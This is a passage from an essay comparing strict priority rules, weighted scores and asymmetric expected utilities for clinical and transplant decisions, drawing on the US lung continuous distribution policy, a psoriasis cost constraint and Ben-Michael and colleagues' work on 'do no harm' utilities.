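In the first year of the lung continuous distribution policy, the transplant rate rose from 281 to 327 per 100 patient-years of waiting, while the rate of deaths and removals for being too sick fell from 24 to 17. Survival six months after a transplant was the same as before, according to *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*, a summary from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant network.

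Later figures are less clear. The *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* (Valapour, Masotti and colleagues) reports that the death rate among adults on the waiting list rose from 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 to 16.2 in 2024, and suggests that the increase may be a temporary effect of the transition. The transplant rate continued to rise, to 352 in 2024.

These before-and-after comparisons can't show how much of the improvement came from removing the boundaries. The supply of donors also grew, and the transplant rate had been rising for years. The new score also differs in other ways. For example, it predicts survival over five years after a transplant instead of one.

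The new system also has drawbacks. The share of lungs that travelled 500 miles or more rose from under 15% to over half. HRSA also documented a rise in lungs allocated outside the official order that coincided with the new system. The score may not have caused this, but OPTN's board considered complicated logistics enough of a problem to revise the score. The old zones were unfair to some patients near their edges, but they kept most lungs close to the donor.

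One of the old boundaries put candidates with the donor's blood type first, which probably protected type O patients, who make up about half of the waiting list. They can usually accept only type O organs, while people with other blood types can accept type O organs as well, so the boundary reserved many type O lungs for them. After the change, transplant rates rose for every other blood type but fell slightly for type O. OPTN changed the points for blood type in September 2023, and the rate for type O returned to about its old level. A score can protect a group as well as a boundary does, but only if it gives that group enough points.

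The lung case is good evidence against one particular priority order, which ranks distance above urgency. Distance affects how practical a transplant is, but few people would argue on ethical grounds that it matters more than whether a patient is about to die. Putting urgency first would have fixed the example with the two candidates, but then a patient expected to live 100 days would always rank ahead of one expected to live 101, even if the second would gain many more years from the transplant.

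The lung allocation case is much less relevant to hard constraints that protect a patient from a dangerous treatment. When a boundary puts one candidate lower on the list, the lungs go to someone else, so the question is who benefits more. A contraindication protects the same patient who is denied the drug, and that patient can take another drug if there is a suitable one. The new lung system still has constraints of this kind, such as the separate eligibility rules that candidates must meet before they can receive lungs from a donor with an incompatible blood type.

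### Who sets the order?

Sengupta and Panda criticise clinical AI for converting risks into expected benefits without specifying whose values it uses. Priority rules raise the same question of whose values to use, because someone has to decide which criterion comes first and which failings rule an action out.

An explicit list makes it easier for people to see what to object to. The rule "Nearby candidates come before sicker ones farther away" is easy to understand and dispute. Sengupta and Panda similarly say that hospitals adopt warning signs that trigger immediate action partly because these are easy to teach, audit and defend. A set of weights is harder to judge, as the 2026 revision of the lung score shows.

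The increase in the weight on distance, from 10% to 15%, understates the effect of the revision, which also replaced the formula that converts distance into points. A candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.3 points fewer than one 400 nautical miles away under the original formula, and gets 9 points fewer under the revised one.

Suppose the candidate expected to live 100 days is now 1,000 miles from the donor, and the one expected to live 330 days is still 240 miles away. The sicker candidate leads by 7.9 points under the original score, but under the revised score trails by 0.3 and gets the offer second.

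When the weights in a score must add up to 100, changing one also changes the others. A revision meant to simplify logistics lowered the maximum for being under 18 from 20 points to 18.89. In a priority list, we can change the cutoff for one constraint without changing the others, though this may still affect which options reach the later steps.

The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), a patient group, also objected to the process, saying that the board had approved the change without clear public communication or patient engagement, and despite unanimous opposition from the network's own lung committee. The board used an emergency procedure that allows public comment only after a change takes effect. The change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts it permanently. The American Society of Transplantation (AST, 2021) had already asked, in comments on the original plan, how the network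 would change the weights and whether the public would have a say.

However, patients and doctors did contest the weights. By the time the Lung Transplant Foundation made its final appeal for comments, nearly 350 people had submitted one through its website. They could do so because OPTN publishes its weights and formulas. A secret priority list would be harder to challenge than a published score, and a long list, such as a radiotherapy wish-list, can be hard to follow. A short published list is easiest to contest, but publication probably matters more than whether the rule is a list or a score.

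It also matters who can lift a constraint. In the psoriasis case, the system removes the biologic because the patient can't afford it, but affordability isn't fixed like an allergy. An insurer might agree to cover the drug, a charity or the manufacturer might help, or a relative might pay. If the system removes the drug without mentioning it, the patient may never find out that it would have been the best treatment, and so have no reason to look for help.

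Instead of removing the biologic, the system could list it separately as ruled out only by cost, show the price it assumed, and restore the drug if the patient finds a way to pay. A doctor who knows about the option can also apply for funding before settling for a weaker treatment. Discussing a drug that the patient can't get takes time and may cause distress, and some patients might go into debt to pay for it. These are reasons for the doctor to raise the subject carefully, but they don't justify hiding the option from both doctor and patient.

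A cost constraint can also hide whose decision it is. A system may rule out a drug because the patient can't afford it or because the health service won't pay for it, but the patient can appeal against the health service's decision. The system should therefore record the reason for each constraint and who has the authority to lift it.

No single person should set every priority. If a choice affects only the patient, such as whether to accept more side effects for a better chance of clear skin, the patient should decide what comes first. Safety limits that apply to everyone need clinical evidence, so a hospital committee or regulator is better placed to set them. The warfarin trial shows that clinicians also need a quick way to request an exception. For scarce resources such as lungs, neither the patient nor the patient's doctor can set the order, because every candidate has a reason to want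 a different one. That decision needs a public process that gives the people affected a say before the order takes effect.

### Caution without strict priority

Expected utility can count some harms as much worse than others and still allow a large enough benefit to outweigh those harms. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2023) uses expected utility to express the medical principle "do no harm". It treats causing the death of a patient who would otherwise have survived as worse than failing to save one who would otherwise have died.

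An ordinary utility function can't fully express this difference. If a patient dies after treatment, it assigns the same value whether the treatment killed the patient or the patient would have died anyway. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore assign values based on what would happen to each patient with and without treatment. The table shows the value of treating a patient compared with not treating them.

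| | Would survive without treatment | Would die without treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive with treatment | −c | g − c |
| Would die with treatment | −l − c | −c |

Here g is the value of saving a patient, l is the loss from killing one, and c is the cost of treatment. If l is larger than g, the system is more reluctant to cause a death than to allow one. On average, treatment is worthwhile when

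g × (share of patients saved) − l × (share killed) > c

No study can measure these two shares directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. Suppose a perfect trial finds that 80% of patients survive with treatment and 70% without it. Both columns in this table would fit that result.

| Per 100 patients | Fewest deaths caused | Most deaths caused |
|---|---|---|
| Survive either way | 70 | 50 |
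| Saved by treatment | 10 | 30 |
| Killed by treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Die either way | 20 | 0 |

If saving a patient and killing one count equally, the unknown split doesn't matter, because treatment saves 10 more patients than it kills in both columns. But suppose killing a patient is three times as bad as failing to save one, and treatment costs nothing. The net value of treating 100 patients is then +10 in the first column and −30 in the second, so we can't tell from the trial whether to treat them.

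Ben-Michael and colleagues deal with this by minimising the largest possible loss compared with another policy. The decision depends on which policy is used for comparison. In this example, if that policy is never to treat anyone, the system should withhold treatment, because treating could turn out 30 points worse. If it is always to treat, the system should treat, because withholding could turn out 10 points worse. The comparison can also be with an ideal policy that knows the true split. The system could then lose at most 30 points by treating and 10 by withholding, so it should withhold.

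The researchers applied the method to patients with possible pulmonary hypertension (high pressure in the arteries of the lungs) to learn rules for which of them should have right heart catheterisation, a test in which a doctor threads a thin tube into the right side of the heart. They varied how much worse they counted causing a death through the test than failing to prevent one. The rules differed substantially depending on that ratio and on the comparison policy. Limiting the number of patients the test might harm also increased the number it might fail to save.

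A strict priority on never causing a death would be simpler, but it would forbid the test for any patient it might kill, however many lives it could save. Suppose a treatment raised survival from 70% to 95%. It would kill at most 5 patients in 100, and if it killed 5, it would save 30. Even if killing a patient is three times as bad as failing to save one, the benefit would exceed the harm by the equivalent of at least 15 lives saved per 100 patients. Strict priority would still rule out the treatment unless we could be sure that it killed nobody.

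A hard constraint could instead allow a small risk, for example by permitting a treatment only if it kills no more than 5% of patients. The treatment that raises survival to 95% passes. But the one that raises it to 80% might kill anywhere from 0% to 20%, so we have the same problem of not knowing how many deaths the treatment caused. A limit on the share of treated patients who die would be easy to check, but a 15% limit would reject the treatment that lowers deaths from 30% to 20%.

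A defender of hard constraints can fairly object that someone has to choose how much worse killing a patient is than failing to save one, and that the resulting rules are sensitive to this ratio. But a precise ratio isn't always necessary. In the example where survival rises from 70% to 80%, treatment is worthwhile whatever the true split between patients it saves and patients it kills, as long as killing a patient is no more than 1.5 times as bad as failing to save one. Ben-Michael and colleagues also translate their results into the largest shares of patients that each rule might harm or fail to save. A hospital committee could discuss those figures more easily than an abstract ratio.

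Asymmetric utilities are therefore a better way than strict priority to express caution about risks that vary in size and come with large benefits. They add little when a recorded fact, such as a severe penicillin allergy, makes a drug clearly dangerous and a good alternative is available. A hard constraint can then block the drug without anyone estimating how many patients it would save or kill.
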